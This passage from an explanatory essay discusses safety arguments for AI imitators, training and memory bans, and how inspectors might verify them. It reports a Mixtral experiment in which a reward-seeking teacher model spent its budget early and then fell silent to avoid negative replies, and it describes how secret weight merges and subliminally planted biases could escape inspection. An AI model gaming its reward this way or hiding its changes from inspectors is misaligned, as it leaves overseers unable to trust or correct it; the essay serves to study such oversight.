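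The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an ordinary language model. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher that was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With the larger budget, it used most of the budget early on and then mostly said nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral, which was apparently better than risking a negative reply. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons. This result is far from catastrophic, and silence is simple for a different reason than the theorem's dangerous plans, which are simple because they earn the most reward. But it shows that a model can use its KL budget to switch to a simple behaviour that few real teachers would adopt.

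Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what a person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose a bookkeeper must either approve or reject an odd invoice, and three hypotheses put the chance that she approves it at 70%, 60% and 10%. The imitator then approves it 10% of the time, rejects it 30% of the time, and asks a person for help the other 60%. If one of the hypotheses correctly describes human behaviour, anything a person would never do gets a probability of zero, and the penalty for it becomes infinite.

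Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it wouldn't cap ability. The researchers expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" while ruling out actions that no person would take. That could support Cohen and Hutter's kind of safety argument but not Conjecture's.

### What a pure imitator gives up

A developer could avoid these problems by using no reward and keeping the weights frozen, but the bookkeepers would then never get much better at their jobs. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that this drawback is fundamental, because people are useful largely for what they keep learning over months and years. Developers could add a loop that updates the weights, but the safety argument for imitators would then no longer cover the part of the system that changes.

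The stricter bans would make this drawback worse. Claude Opus 5.5 got better at the invented text games by reading records of its earlier rounds, so resetting it after each round would have made it start every round as a beginner. A firm using a copy under the reset rule would in effect get a new hire every day, well-read but with no experience of the job. Competitors not bound by the rule would have a strong incentive to let their copies keep their experience.

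One reply to Byrnes is that imitators don't need constant learning, and that occasional fine-tuning, perhaps on their own reasoning, might be enough. On this view, a better imitator could also copy the way people learn, with imitation still its only objective. Byrnes doubts that this is practical, and without a convincing counterexample his argument seems stronger. Occasional fine-tuning is more plausible, because it already works in the Microsoft loop and at Cursor. But both train on their copies' own work, which a training ban forbids.

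A developer could keep the ban and fine-tune on new records of people instead. If a few hundred bookkeepers agreed to record their screens each year, the model could learn new tax rules and software from them while still being trained only to imitate people. It would lag behind the people it copied and would depend on some of them staying in the trade. It would also still pool the skills of everyone recorded, so this approach would do more to limit its skill at any one task than the range of its skills.

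### Checking from outside

Some of these bans are fairly easy for an outsider to test. An inspector could pose as an ordinary customer, hire a copy, and teach it an invented rule, such as that a nonexistent bank marks refunds with the letter Q. If the inspector hires another copy under a different name the next day and it can state the rule, the copies share a memory. If next year's model can state it, the developer has probably trained on customers' records.

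If the model doesn't know the rule, the inspector can conclude much less, because training often loses rare lessons and a system like Gboard's deliberately hides what any one user contributed. Planting the same rule through sixty accounts would make the test more sensitive. The inspector would also miss any memory that copies share only within one company.

Inspectors can more easily confirm that weights are frozen if the developer cooperates. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the released file, a short code that changes if any weight does, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprints of the files on the developer's servers. A match would show that those copies hadn't trained or merged since release. It wouldn't show whether the developer had revealed all its servers, or what it was training elsewhere for the next release.

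Inspectors would need the training data for that, and reading it may not be enough. Dang and colleagues had an AI auditor check 1,200 of their filtered records. The auditor removed one, and the students' bad habit didn't weaken.

Better tools may come. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers a teacher's hidden instructions from its data, even when the data didn't change the student. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes the data would cause can point towards a bias they had planted in the teacher. But both studies tested for a single planted bias, and a thousand copies would learn far more varied things in a year of bookkeeping. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where training data came from and testing the model that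 wrote it. This looks more promising for a training ban, which is a rule about the origin of text. But it depends on honest records, and much of the text on the web isn't labeled with who or what wrote it.

A secret merge could be the hardest violation to detect. An inspector who has the separately trained files can add up their changes and compare the total with the new model. If the developer has deleted those files, the inspector has only the merged weights, which look like any other model's.

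Under the reset rule, an inspector can easily confirm that a copy starts the day with no notes, but would then have to read through each firm's ledgers and decide which comments were ordinary bookkeeping and which were one copy's advice to the next.
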